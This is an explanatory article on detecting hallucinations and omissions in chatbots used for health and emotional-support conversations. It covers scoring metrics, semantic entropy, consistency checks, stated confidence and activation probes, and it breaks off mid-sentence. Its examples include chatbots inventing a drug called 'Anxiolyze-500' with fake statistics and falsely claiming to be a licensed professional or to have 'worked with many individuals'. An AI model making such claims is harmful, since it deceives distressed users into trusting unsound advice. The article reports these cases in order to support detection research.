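# Detecting hallucinations in language models used for sensitive conversations

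## What counts as a hallucination, and what makes a conversation sensitive?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. When a model presents a false claim or something that doesn't exist as fact, researchers call it a hallucination. A detector is any procedure that takes a model's answer and returns a score, or a yes or no, for whether it contains a hallucination. Detectors matter most when readers are likely to act on an answer without checking it, as is often the case when people ask chatbots about their health, distress or relationships.

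### Four ways for an answer to go wrong

Hussain, Malin and colleagues (2026), in *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions*, give three chatbot replies from their work on a mental-health dataset, and the three fail quite differently. In one, a user asks which medication doctors commonly prescribe for anxiety, and the chatbot names "Anxiolyze-500", adding that over 80% of psychiatrists recommend it as a first choice. In another, a user mentions thoughts of self-harm, and the chatbot suggests talking to a trusted friend or relative. In the last, a user asks about transcranial magnetic stimulation, a treatment for depression that uses magnetic pulses, and the answer begins "As a licensed mental health professional". (The first two are illustrations of the dataset's labels. The last comes from a reply that the researchers ran through their detector.)

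The claim about Anxiolyze-500 is a factuality error, a statement that conflicts with facts about the world, because neither the drug nor the statistic exists. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), separates errors that contradict a known fact, such as the wrong capital for Saudi Arabia, from fabrications like this one. Someone checking a contradiction will eventually find the correct fact, but a search for a fabricated drug returns nothing, as would a search for a real drug missing from the database.

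The self-harm reply contains no false sentence, and its advice to talk to someone you trust is decent. But the reply is dangerous because it doesn't give a crisis line, mention emergency services or professional help, or try to find out how urgent the danger is. Missing information that makes an answer unsafe or misleading is called an omission. Omissions are not hallucinations, though researchers often measure the two together. To catch an omission, a checker needs a description of what a good answer would contain, which a person has to supply. The self-harm reply is arguably the worst of the three, so a low hallucination rate is poor evidence that a chatbot is safe.

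The "licensed professional" reply opens with a false claim about the speaker. Strictly, this is also a factuality error, since no chatbot holds a licence, but a medical database would not reveal it, and the rest of the reply may be accurate. The false claim does harm by leading the reader to give the rest more weight. Hussain and colleagues report a similar reply in which a chatbot told an anxious user that it had "worked with many individuals" with such feelings. Refuting that claim takes no research, but it is hard to notice because the sentence reads as courtesy.

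A faithfulness error also requires a text that someone has given the model. Suppose a patient's record lists only an allergy to penicillin, and a model's summary adds an allergy to sulfa drugs. The summary is unfaithful even if the patient has that allergy, because the record does not support the addition. Alansari and Luqman call an unsupported addition like this extrinsic, and a statement that contradicts the source (here, that the patient tolerates penicillin) intrinsic.

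A statement can also be faithful to its source and still be false. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a feature that lets US users connect their medical records to the chatbot, and it warns that a record may still list a medication the person has stopped taking. A summary that repeats the old entry is faithful to the record but wrong about what the person takes now. Whether a statement counts as a hallucination therefore depends on the reference a checker compares it with, which may be a document, a record, a database or an expert's verdict.

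Researchers define hallucination differently. Alansari and Luqman classify ignored instructions and arithmetic mistakes as faithfulness errors. Hussain and colleagues used a language model to grade replies and told it to count unverifiable statements as well as false ones. A wider definition produces a higher hallucination rate from the same set of answers, which is a reason for caution when comparing figures from different studies.

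### Why the falsehoods are fluent, and what detection leaves undone

A language model learns from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which others, then writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation. Nothing in that step checks whether the sentence is true. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) describes the result as statistical correlation in place of grounded fact. The likely continuation is usually true where the training text covers a subject well. Where coverage is thin, outdated or contradictory, the model still produces a continuation, in equally confident wording. The name "Anxiolyze-500", for example, looks plausible because doctors call anxiety-reducing drugs anxiolytics and the number resembles a dose. An early mistake also becomes part of the text the model continues from, so later sentences tend to elaborate on it. Alansari and Luqman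 point out that older, simpler language models often produced plain nonsense, which made their errors easy to spot. Some authors consider plausible errors an unavoidable consequence of generating text this way.

Lamba and colleagues sort research on hallucinations by when it intervenes. Prevention changes the training data or the training process so that fewer hallucinations arise. Detection identifies a hallucination after it has occurred. Mitigation, in their scheme, repairs or trims the faulty output. For Anxiolyze-500, prevention would stop the model from inventing the drug, detection would flag the sentence, and mitigation would correct the reply. A flag alone doesn't protect the user, because someone still has to decide whether the system should delete the sentence, warn the user, ask a clinician or do nothing. When a user is waiting for a reply, there are only seconds to do so.

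People can easily mistake progress in preventing hallucinations for progress in detecting them. When a company reports that its new model makes fewer errors, that doesn't show whether anything would catch the errors that remain. OpenAI's account of its health feature mostly describes better models, which the company trains for health conversations and tests against physicians' scenarios. For the remaining mistakes, the company encourages people to verify important information themselves.

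People may rarely check what a chatbot tells them. *State of the Prompt*, a Rutgers University study of a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by volunteers in the United States, found that users discussing politics asked for evidence 0.22% of the time and brought in an outside source 0.36% of the time. A person with a frightening diagnosis may well check more carefully than someone discussing politics, or check somewhere that leaves no trace in the chat. Still, these low rates are a reason to doubt safeguards that depend on users checking.

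### Sensitive and relational conversations

A sensitive conversation is one about health, distress, self-harm or close relationships, where a false statement can harm the person who relies on it. That reliance matters as much as the topic. A false statement about antidepressant withdrawal may do much more harm to someone deciding whether to stop their tablets than to a pharmacology student answering a quiz question. A detector that checks only the answer cannot tell which of them will read it.

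OpenAI uses the phrase "sensitive conversations" somewhat more narrowly. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card: Sensitive Conversations* (2025) deals with signs of psychosis or mania, self-harm, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. An update to ChatGPT's default model raised the share of replies free of disallowed content from 27% to 93% on deliberately difficult mental-health cases, and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance. OpenAI measured hallucination separately, with about four thousand short factual questions unrelated to distress, and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%.

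Those models are more than a year old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones. One set of tests measures whether a reply breaks a content policy, and the other measures whether short facts are right. Neither set covers a false statement made kindly to a person in distress, unless the statement also breaches a policy.

That gap is widest in what may be called a relational conversation, a sensitive conversation in which the model acts as a companion, confidant or emotional support rather than a source of facts. A conversation can become relational partway through, as when someone begins by asking about side effects and ends by describing a marriage. The chatbot that claimed to have "worked with many individuals" was acting in this role, and its false claim served as comfort. Alansari and Luqman allow for a grey area where invention is welcome, as in fiction. A user who sets up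 an imaginary companion has arguably asked for some invention, but Anxiolyze-500 is clearly outside this grey area.

OpenAI reports that more than 300 million people a week bring health-related questions to ChatGPT, up from 230 million in January 2026 according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. This is the company's own count, but surveys also find wide use. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The overall share is 44% among adults under 30 and 17% among those aged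 65 and over. Only 5% of people who use chatbots for health call the information unhelpful, but a fluent false answer can also feel helpful.

Figures for emotional use vary more, mainly because researchers divide by different totals. Citing Pew's research, The Next Web (2026) reports that 10% of US adults use chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. The share seeking emotional support is about twice as high among adults under 30 (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*). *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* (Gotkine, 2026) puts the figure for adolescents at almost one in five.

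The highest figures come from a study described in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026). Nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other mental-health help. Pew's 10% is closer to this than it looks, because about half of US adults use no chatbot, so 10% of adults is roughly 20% of users. Gawel's category is also broader than emotional support alone. Among users with severe psychological distress, almost half had sought such help, so the heaviest use seems to be among the people whom a false or careless answer could hurt most.

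The Rutgers team counted conversations instead of people. About 22% of the panel's ChatGPT conversations concerned health, if emotional support is included. Emotional support was the largest category, at 20% of the health conversations, or a little over 4% of all conversations. The panel consists of volunteers, so these shares may not hold for all users.

### How researchers score a detector

In a made-up example, 10 of 100 answers contain a hallucination, and a detector flags 17 of the 100. The same arithmetic applies to any detector.

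| | Answer contains a hallucination | Answer is sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Detector passes it | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain a hallucination, and a detector flags 17 answers, including 8 of those 10. The base rate is the share of all answers that contain a hallucination, 10 of 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that contain a hallucination, 8 of 17, or 47%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound answers that the detector flags, 9 of 90, or 10%.

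Readers easily confuse precision with the false-alarm rate. This detector wrongly flags only one sound answer in ten, yet more than half of its flags are wrong because sound answers far outnumber hallucinated ones. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is misleading here, because this detector scores 89% and one that never flagged anything would score 90%.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. It is their harmonic mean, which is closer to the lower of the two when they differ. Here it is 2 × 0.47 × 0.80 / (0.47 + 0.80), or about 0.59. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but a sensitive conversation may call for a different weighting. Hussain and colleagues warn about both missed problems and false alarms that disrupt helpful assistance, and a person asking about a drug dose may not want the same balance between them as a person in crisis.

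Precision and F1 also depend on the base rate. Researchers often test on a balanced sample, such as 50 hallucinated and 50 sound answers. On that sample, the same detector would flag 40 of the hallucinated answers and 5 of the sound ones. Precision is now 89% and F1 is 0.84, but the detector is no better than before, because its recall and false-alarm rate have not changed.

Many detectors return a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which to flag an answer. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without a chosen threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random hallucinated answer a higher score than a random sound one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table gives 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. If a flag counts as a score of 1 and a pass as 0, the hallucinated answer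 scores higher in 648 pairs, ties in 234 and scores lower in 18, so the AUROC is 0.85. The same detector has a precision of 47%, so a paper that reported only the AUROC would give most readers too favorable an impression of the detector.

### The trouble with "confabulation"

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. In a survey of 24 of the first authors, 23 agreed that the field should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. The distinction matters because if "I'm not sure, but maybe 50 milligrams" counts as a hallucination, a detector can score points for finding hedges that any reader could see unaided.

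Some researchers dislike the word "hallucination" and prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for the false accounts that some patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in memory, without intending to deceive. The term now has two conflicting meanings in research on language models. Some papers apply it to wrong answers that vary arbitrarily when a model is asked the same question again. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that persist however the question is phrased. They ask a model each question in 30 paraphrases, with several sets of instructions and several settings for the randomness of the output, and call an error a confabulation if no version produces the right answer or an admission of doubt.

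If some version of the question does produce the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the trick question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" People readily answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. The label depends partly on how many paraphrases the researchers try, because one more can always turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. In their tests, the labels settled after about ten paraphrases.

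The claim that a method "detects confabulations" can thus mean that it catches unstable answers or the most persistent ones. Two plainer terms avoid this ambiguity. A varying error is a wrong answer that changes when someone asks the model the same question again, and a repeated error is one that stays the same every time.

The terms "varying error" and "repeated error" do not correspond to Kim and colleagues' two terms, because they describe whether the wrong answer stays the same, while the paraphrase test checks whether the right one ever appears. Suppose a model, asked several times for the maximum daily dose of a drug, says 20 milligrams, then 50, then 35, all of them wrong. This is a varying error, and if no rewording ever produces the correct dose, it is also a confabulation in Kim and colleagues' sense. If the model says 50 every time, this is a repeated error, even if a differently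 worded question would have produced the correct dose. Asking again can expose a varying error, but when an error is repeated, the answers agree, and people can easily mistake that agreement for knowledge.

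## Can a model's uncertainty reveal that it is making something up?

Many detectors compare a model's answer with other answers it might have given to the same question. Disagreement among them exposes errors that vary from one answer to the next, even when no record or database covers the question. These detectors all assume that a model is less certain of an answer it is inventing than of one it has learned. The assumption holds often enough to be useful, but it fails for some of the errors that matter most in health.

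### Doubt about the next word

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Lionel Messi is a". Messi appears often in the training text, so "footballer" gets a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one. After "John Smith is a", many professions are about equally likely, and the one the model picks may well be false.

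Token entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread. If p is the probability of each possible token and ln is the natural logarithm, then

H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If four professions have a probability of 0.25 each, H is ln 4, or about 1.39. If one has 0.97 and three others have 0.01 each, H is only about 0.17. A detector can average these values over a sentence, or take the highest one, since a single invented word is enough to make a sentence false.

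Manakul and colleagues tested uncertainty measures on 1,908 sentences from Wikipedia-style passages that GPT-3 had written. Human annotators judged 73% of the sentences at least partly false. Ranking the sentences by token probability was modestly better than chance at identifying the false ones, with an average precision of about 83%, compared with 73% for a random ranking.

Much of a model's uncertainty about the next word is about phrasing. Asked for the capital of France, a model may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". These phrasings split the probability of the correct answer, so each has a lower probability than the answer itself. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers also score lower than short ones, whatever their content. The usual remedy is to average over the tokens, which has some success in practice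 but little theoretical basis.

A model's uncertainty can also be low when it is making something up. Once it has written the first half of an invented drug name, the second half may follow with near certainty. Low token entropy means the wording was predictable, and a false sentence can be very predictable.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the phrasing problem by computing entropy over meanings. In one example, a model was asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answered "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D", which differs by one letter and is wrong. Semantic entropy checks for this kind of switching in three steps.

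1. Sample. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. One more answer, with the randomness almost off, stands for the model's best attempt.
2. Group. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, that is, if the truth of either would guarantee the truth of the other. The question counts as context, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to the same question. A second language model makes these judgements.
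3. Compute H = −Σ p ln p again, but now with p as the probability of each group. The full method adds up the probabilities of the answers in a group. A simpler "discrete" version uses the group's share of the ten answers, and performs about as well. It also works when a company does not reveal its model's token probabilities.

Suppose someone asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug. Six of the ten answers mean 40 milligrams, three mean 60 and one means 20. The discrete version gives

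H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

Other splits of the ten answers give these values:

| Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.33 |
| 6, 3 and 1 | 0.90 |
| Ten groups of 1 | 2.30 |

A detector with its threshold at 0.5 would flag the dose question. But the entropy calculation doesn't use the correct dose, so if all ten answers had been "60 milligrams", the entropy would be 0 and the answer would pass, even if 60 milligrams were a dangerous overdose.

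The score also depends more on the question than on which answer the user receives. If 40 milligrams is right and the user receives that answer, the detector still flags it. This usually counts as a false alarm, though arguably a welcome one, since four answers in ten would have been wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and school arithmetic, with six open models. Its average AUROC over the 30 combinations was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wording and 0.698 for P(True), a method that shows the model its own candidate answers and measures the probability that it labels the main one true. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and it needs no labelled examples of hallucinations.

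A chatbot's reply usually contains many claims, so the researchers adapted the method to longer text. They used GPT-4 to write short biographies of 21 people and split these into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The spread of the answers identified doubtful claims better than asking GPT-4 directly did. The method adds a lot of work, since a health reply with twelve claims and two questions per claim would need 72 new answers, which would then have to be grouped.

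Grouping the answers by meaning is the step most likely to go wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model answered a question about a television launch with "1998" and "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the grouping treated them as different meanings and the detector raised a false alarm. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, point out that the result can also depend on the order of the answers, because the original procedure compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group. Suppose the judging model treats "about 20 mg" as equivalent to both "20 mg" and "18 mg", but doesn't treat those two as equivalent to each other. If "about 20 mg" comes first, all three answers form one group and the entropy is 0, but if "20 mg" comes first, "18 mg" gets its own group and the entropy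 is 0.64.

Li and Du let an answer belong partly to several groups and report steadier estimates, especially when there are few samples. But their method still measures how much the answers vary, so it would miss a made-up answer that the model gave ten times out of ten.

Farquhar and colleagues target errors that vary when a model answers the same question repeatedly. They explicitly exclude mistakes that a model makes consistently because its training data contained them, such as common misconceptions. They argue that varying errors are still a main kind of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a trained classifier that could in principle have caught other kinds too. This evidence is suggestive at best, since the classifier may have been weak and the models date from 2023.

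### Asking again, and asking differently

SelfCheckGPT, by Manakul and colleagues, is a year older than this version of semantic entropy and checks a reply sentence by sentence. It draws 20 more replies to the same prompt. For each sentence in the original, a language model then labels each new reply "yes" if it supports the sentence and "no" if it doesn't. The sentence's score is the average of these labels, with "yes" counted as 0 and "no" as 1, so a sentence that 14 of the 20 replies fail to support scores 0.7. Four other versions compare the replies in different ways, such as with a classifier that detects contradictions.

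On the GPT-3 sentences, SelfCheckGPT clearly beat the measures that use token probabilities. But those sentences were a favourable test, because nearly three quarters of them were at least partly false and many passages were entirely invented. An invented life story tends to change completely when the model writes it again. A health chatbot is more likely to produce a mostly sound reply with one wrong sentence.

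Repeating a question also fails to reveal an error when the model gives the same wrong answer each time, but rewording the question can expose it. In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) repeatedly asked a model whether 3691 is a prime number. It is, but the model kept answering that it was not, wrongly giving 7 and 13 as divisors (7 and 19 in one repeat). When the researchers asked instead whether 3691 can be divided only by 1 and itself, the same model answered yes.

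SAC3 detects hallucinations by checking whether answers stay consistent when the question is reworded or given to a second model. A language model rewords the question several times and discards any versions that change its meaning. The original model answers the reworded questions, and a second model answers both those and the original question. The detector compares question-and-answer pairs rather than answers alone, because a "no" to one wording can mean the same as a "yes" to another. The hallucination score rises as more pairs disagree with the original question and answer.

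The reported AUROCs are 0.994 and 0.970 on two sets of yes-or-no questions, and 0.880 and 0.772 on two sets with open answers, where simple repetition scored 13.8 and 6.7 points lower. The near-perfect yes-or-no results deserve little weight. In the prime-number set, every number was prime, so the right answer was always "yes" and every hallucinated answer was the same ready-made "no". The open-answer results are a better guide to ordinary use, and they show a worthwhile but uneven gain over repetition.

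Zhang and colleagues also describe the opposite failure, in which a consistency check would flag a correct answer. A model answered a question about a US senator correctly, then gave several wrong answers when they asked again with more randomness. The problem is likely to be worse in advice and emotional support, because ten good replies to a grieving person may have few sentences in common.

### A score from a single answer

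Ten or twenty extra answers take time and money while a user waits. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, went back to token entropy to see how much they could get from one answer. Their Calibrated Entropy Score uses the answer's mean token entropy and its highest token entropy. To judge whether these are unusual, the researchers first collect token entropies from a reference set of answers, ideally ones that a judge has found sound. If F(x) is the share of reference values no higher than x, the score is

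CES = √(F(mean) × F(highest)).

If an answer's mean uncertainty exceeds 60% of the reference values and its highest uncertainty exceeds 99% of them, its score is √(0.60 × 0.99), or about 0.77. Including the highest value lets one very uncertain word raise the score of an otherwise fluent answer.

The researchers tested the score on ten models and eight question sets, and compared it with 16 other methods. A version that needs no labels won two thirds of its head-to-head comparisons, including 72% of those against semantic entropy. Its average rank was statistically level with those of the best methods, several of which need many samples. This is a good result for a method that adds almost no computation to producing an answer.

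With GPT-4o mini, the AUROC of the Calibrated Entropy Score ranged from 0.62 to 0.74 over the eight question sets, and that of semantic entropy from 0.53 to 0.65. On the biomedical questions, the two methods scored 0.70 and 0.60 with GPT-4o mini, but only 0.58 and 0.57 with Llama 3 8B, which is not far above guessing. The average of 0.79 from 2024 does not carry over to every model. The labels differ too, since Villani and colleagues had a small model decide which answers were hallucinated. They also built the reference from the same 500 answers they used to test the score, which may inflate its results. With GPT-4o mini, the plain average of token entropy scored 0.69 on the biomedical questions, nearly matching the Calibrated Entropy Score's 0.70.

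Villani and colleagues also prove that the score's misses and false alarms become exponentially rarer as answers get longer. The proof assumes that token entropies are independent and are higher in hallucinated answers than in sound ones. If a model has learned something false from its training data, the entropies may look the same in both kinds of answer, and the researchers state that no test of this kind can then tell them apart. Answers of fewer than ten tokens are also a problem, and many answers about a dose are that short.

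### "I am 80% sure"

The simplest approach is to ask the model how sure it is, which works with any chatbot and doesn't require token probabilities or extra samples. A reader who sees "80%" needs the number to be well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers with that label are right. A detector only needs the number to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

Researchers often evaluate stated confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An answer with 80% confidence scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence each time has an expected score of 0.1875.

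ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some questions needed careful calculation, and others were close to unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367 despite being one of Google's newer models.

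The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a low score alone doesn't show that a model's stated confidence is informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right. If it had stated 82.7% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.143. It scored 0.103, so its stated confidence did separate right answers from wrong ones to some extent. However, none of the questions concerned health, and all of these models now have successors.

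Models' confidence estimates are much less accurate on harder tasks. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical problems that it rated itself at least 50% likely to resolve. Its average estimate was 62%, but it resolved 10% of the problems. Some of that gap arises because choosing problems with high estimates also favors overestimates. The problems it resolved tended to have higher estimates than the rest, so even badly inflated estimates can help show which answers to distrust.

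The confidence a small model states often does not indicate whether its answer is made up. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models' average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and well above the confidence implied by their token probabilities.

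Calibration also varies by language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence was about as well calibrated as token probability in English. In African languages, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probability. Testing a health chatbot in English may therefore be a poor guide to how far to trust it when it says it is sure in another language.

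A model's stated confidence seems to be partly a learned way of speaking. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity contains a well-calibrated signal of whether its answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the confidence it states. Training a model to follow instructions and please human raters raises its stated confidence further.

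Even a perfectly calibrated model would produce many hallucinations. If it gives 10,000 answers with 90% confidence, about 1,000 of them will be wrong. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can earn a good calibration score and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never changes what it says.

### Errors that survive every rephrasing

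A model's uncertainty is most useful if it can expose an error that the reply states with confidence. Kim and colleagues examined this with 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had to answer short factual questions from memory. The questions came from two public collections, TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

The rephrasing test separated correctable errors (which the paper calls "semantic illusions") from persistent ones ("confabulations"). The model counted as openly unsure on a question if it admitted doubt on at least one version and answered none correctly. The detectors received only the original question, not the results of this sorting.

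The researchers sorted the errors twice, first using only instructions that asked for a short answer, then adding one that said "If uncertain, say: I don't know." The table shows how seven uncertainty-based detectors performed on each kind of error.

| | Persistent | Correctable | Openly unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the invitation to admit doubt** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 36% | 62% | 2% |
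| Average hallucination score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Missed by the detectors | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| **With the invitation** | | | |
| Share of wrong answers | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| Average hallucination score | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed by the detectors | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |

When one added sentence invited the models to express doubt, they did so for most of the persistent errors, which makes it an easy improvement for any chatbot. The models still asserted the remaining errors, and the detectors missed half of those.

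In both rounds, the detectors gave their highest scores to the openly unsure cases. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because they do not regard admitted doubt as hallucination. That seems right as a criticism of how researchers report results, but a little harsh on the detectors. A case was labeled "openly unsure" if the model admitted doubt even once, under any version of the question. Its reply to the original question may therefore have been a confident falsehood, in which case a user would want a high score.

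The 50.4% figure is an average over seven detectors with a standard deviation of 33.5 points, so some did far better than others. Persistent errors had also become rare by then. Out of every 100 wrong answers in these tests, the detectors missed roughly 2 persistent errors and 23 that another wording could have corrected.

Detectors that rely on expressions of doubt worked best on answers that contained them and worst on persistent errors, which don't. Among the uncertainty signals, those from the model's internal activity were best at detecting persistent errors. These errors were even harder to correct than to detect, and only methods that supplied outside knowledge fixed a meaningful share, about 20%.

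Both models are small by current standards, and answering a trivia question in one line is very different from discussing someone's medication. A larger model may make fewer persistent errors, or make them on different subjects. The study is good evidence that the blind spot exists, but it doesn't show how large it is in a health chatbot.

### A popular health myth

Research does not support the common belief that asking someone about suicidal thoughts will put the idea into their head, but people have repeated it for decades. Current models may well get this right. But suppose a model had learned the myth from its training text, and a worried parent asked it whether to raise the subject with their child.

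The model would probably advise against it in fluent, predictable wording, so token entropy would be low. Ten repeated answers would all have the same meaning, giving a semantic entropy of 0. All 20 of SelfCheckGPT's extra replies would support the claim, and the model's stated confidence would probably be high. SAC3 has a better chance of detecting the error because it rewords the question, and the new wording might bring out a correction of the myth that was also in the training text. A second model helps only if it hasn't learned the same myth, and models trained on similar text may share it.

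"Anxiolyze-500", the invented drug, is much easier to detect this way. Nothing in the training text determines its name, so the model would probably give a different one if asked again. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes similar instability in a test of GPT-4 on drug interactions, where the output changed when researchers repeated identical queries. Uncertainty is therefore a reasonable check on obscure details and outright inventions, but a poor one on falsehoods that many people have written down.

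None of these studies measured what share of a chatbot's health errors are confident ones. Kim and colleagues expect that as models learn to admit doubt, most of the remaining errors will be confident, which would make uncertainty less useful for detecting them.

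## Can a hallucination be read from the model's internal activity?

When a model repeatedly gives the same false answer in the same confident words, its output shows little sign of the error, but its internal activity may reveal more. In Kim and colleagues' tests, signals from inside the model did better on these persistent errors than other uncertainty signals. Researchers usually read such signals with a probe, a small classifier that takes numbers from inside the model and estimates how likely the text is to be false.

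### Training a probe

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. At each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations, with about 4,000 in a model of this size. Training shapes these numbers to help the model predict the next token, and nobody assigns them meanings, but their values may still differ between true and false text.

To train a probe, researchers collect answers, label each one as sound or hallucinated, run them through the model and record the activations h at a chosen layer. They then fit a logistic regression:

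p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in w, adds up the products and an offset b, and uses σ to turn the total into a probability p. A total of 2 gives a p of about 0.88, and a total of −2 gives about 0.12. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that p is high for the hallucinated answers and low for the sound ones. The fitted probe can then score new text token by token as the model writes it, with almost no extra computation.

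A probe with thousands of weights can memorise its training answers. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained one on 15,090 labelled answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.9995 on those answers but only 0.801 on new ones. When they penalised large weights more heavily, probes on four different models reached AUROCs between 0.886 and 0.900 on new answers.

The approach goes back to Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who trained a classifier on activations to separate true statements from false ones. Their title, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, overstates what the method can show, because a successful classifier shows that activations differ between two sets of text but not what the difference is.

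### A shift in the average

Many later probes were much more elaborate, with components that track changes across layers or search for special subspaces. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) found little need for these components. The researchers ran about 30,000 ready-made examples, some correct and some hallucinated, through Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The examples came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and from two dialogue collections, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial.

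If μ₁ is the average of the activations for hallucinated answers and μ₀ the average for sound ones, the mean shift is

δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

The activations can be pictured as two overlapping clouds of points, with δ as the arrow from the centre of one to the centre of the other. Ranking answers only by how far they lie along this arrow gave an average AUROC of 0.834. With that direction removed from the activations, a probe on what remained scored 0.499, about the same as guessing.

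A logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights scored 0.952. It did better than the arrow alone mainly because it also accounts for how activations vary within each cloud. None of twelve more complicated designs improved on it, and a small neural network came within 0.002 of it in every test. Averaging the probes from five layers gave 0.954. Methods that needed no training, such as token entropy or asking the model whether its answer was true, scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

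These high scores were measured on answers the models had been given to read. In a pilot with an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, a probe scored 0.943 on ready-made answers, but the mean shift from those answers scored 0.477 on answers the model had written itself. The answers a chatbot writes are the ones that matter to its users, and whether simple probes are enough for those is still an open question. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that non-linear probes beat linear ones at marking individual tokens in free-form text.

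### Flagging invented names as the model writes

A reader given a single score for a long reply can't tell which sentence to distrust. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to score every token of a model's answers as the model wrote them. The probes targeted entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

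The labels came from another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web and marked each entity as supported or not. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In passages with planted errors, the procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

Labelling whole entities creates a problem for training. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, so a probe that learned to flag every token would learn a lot of noise. The researchers gave each entity the highest score among its tokens and trained the probe to minimise

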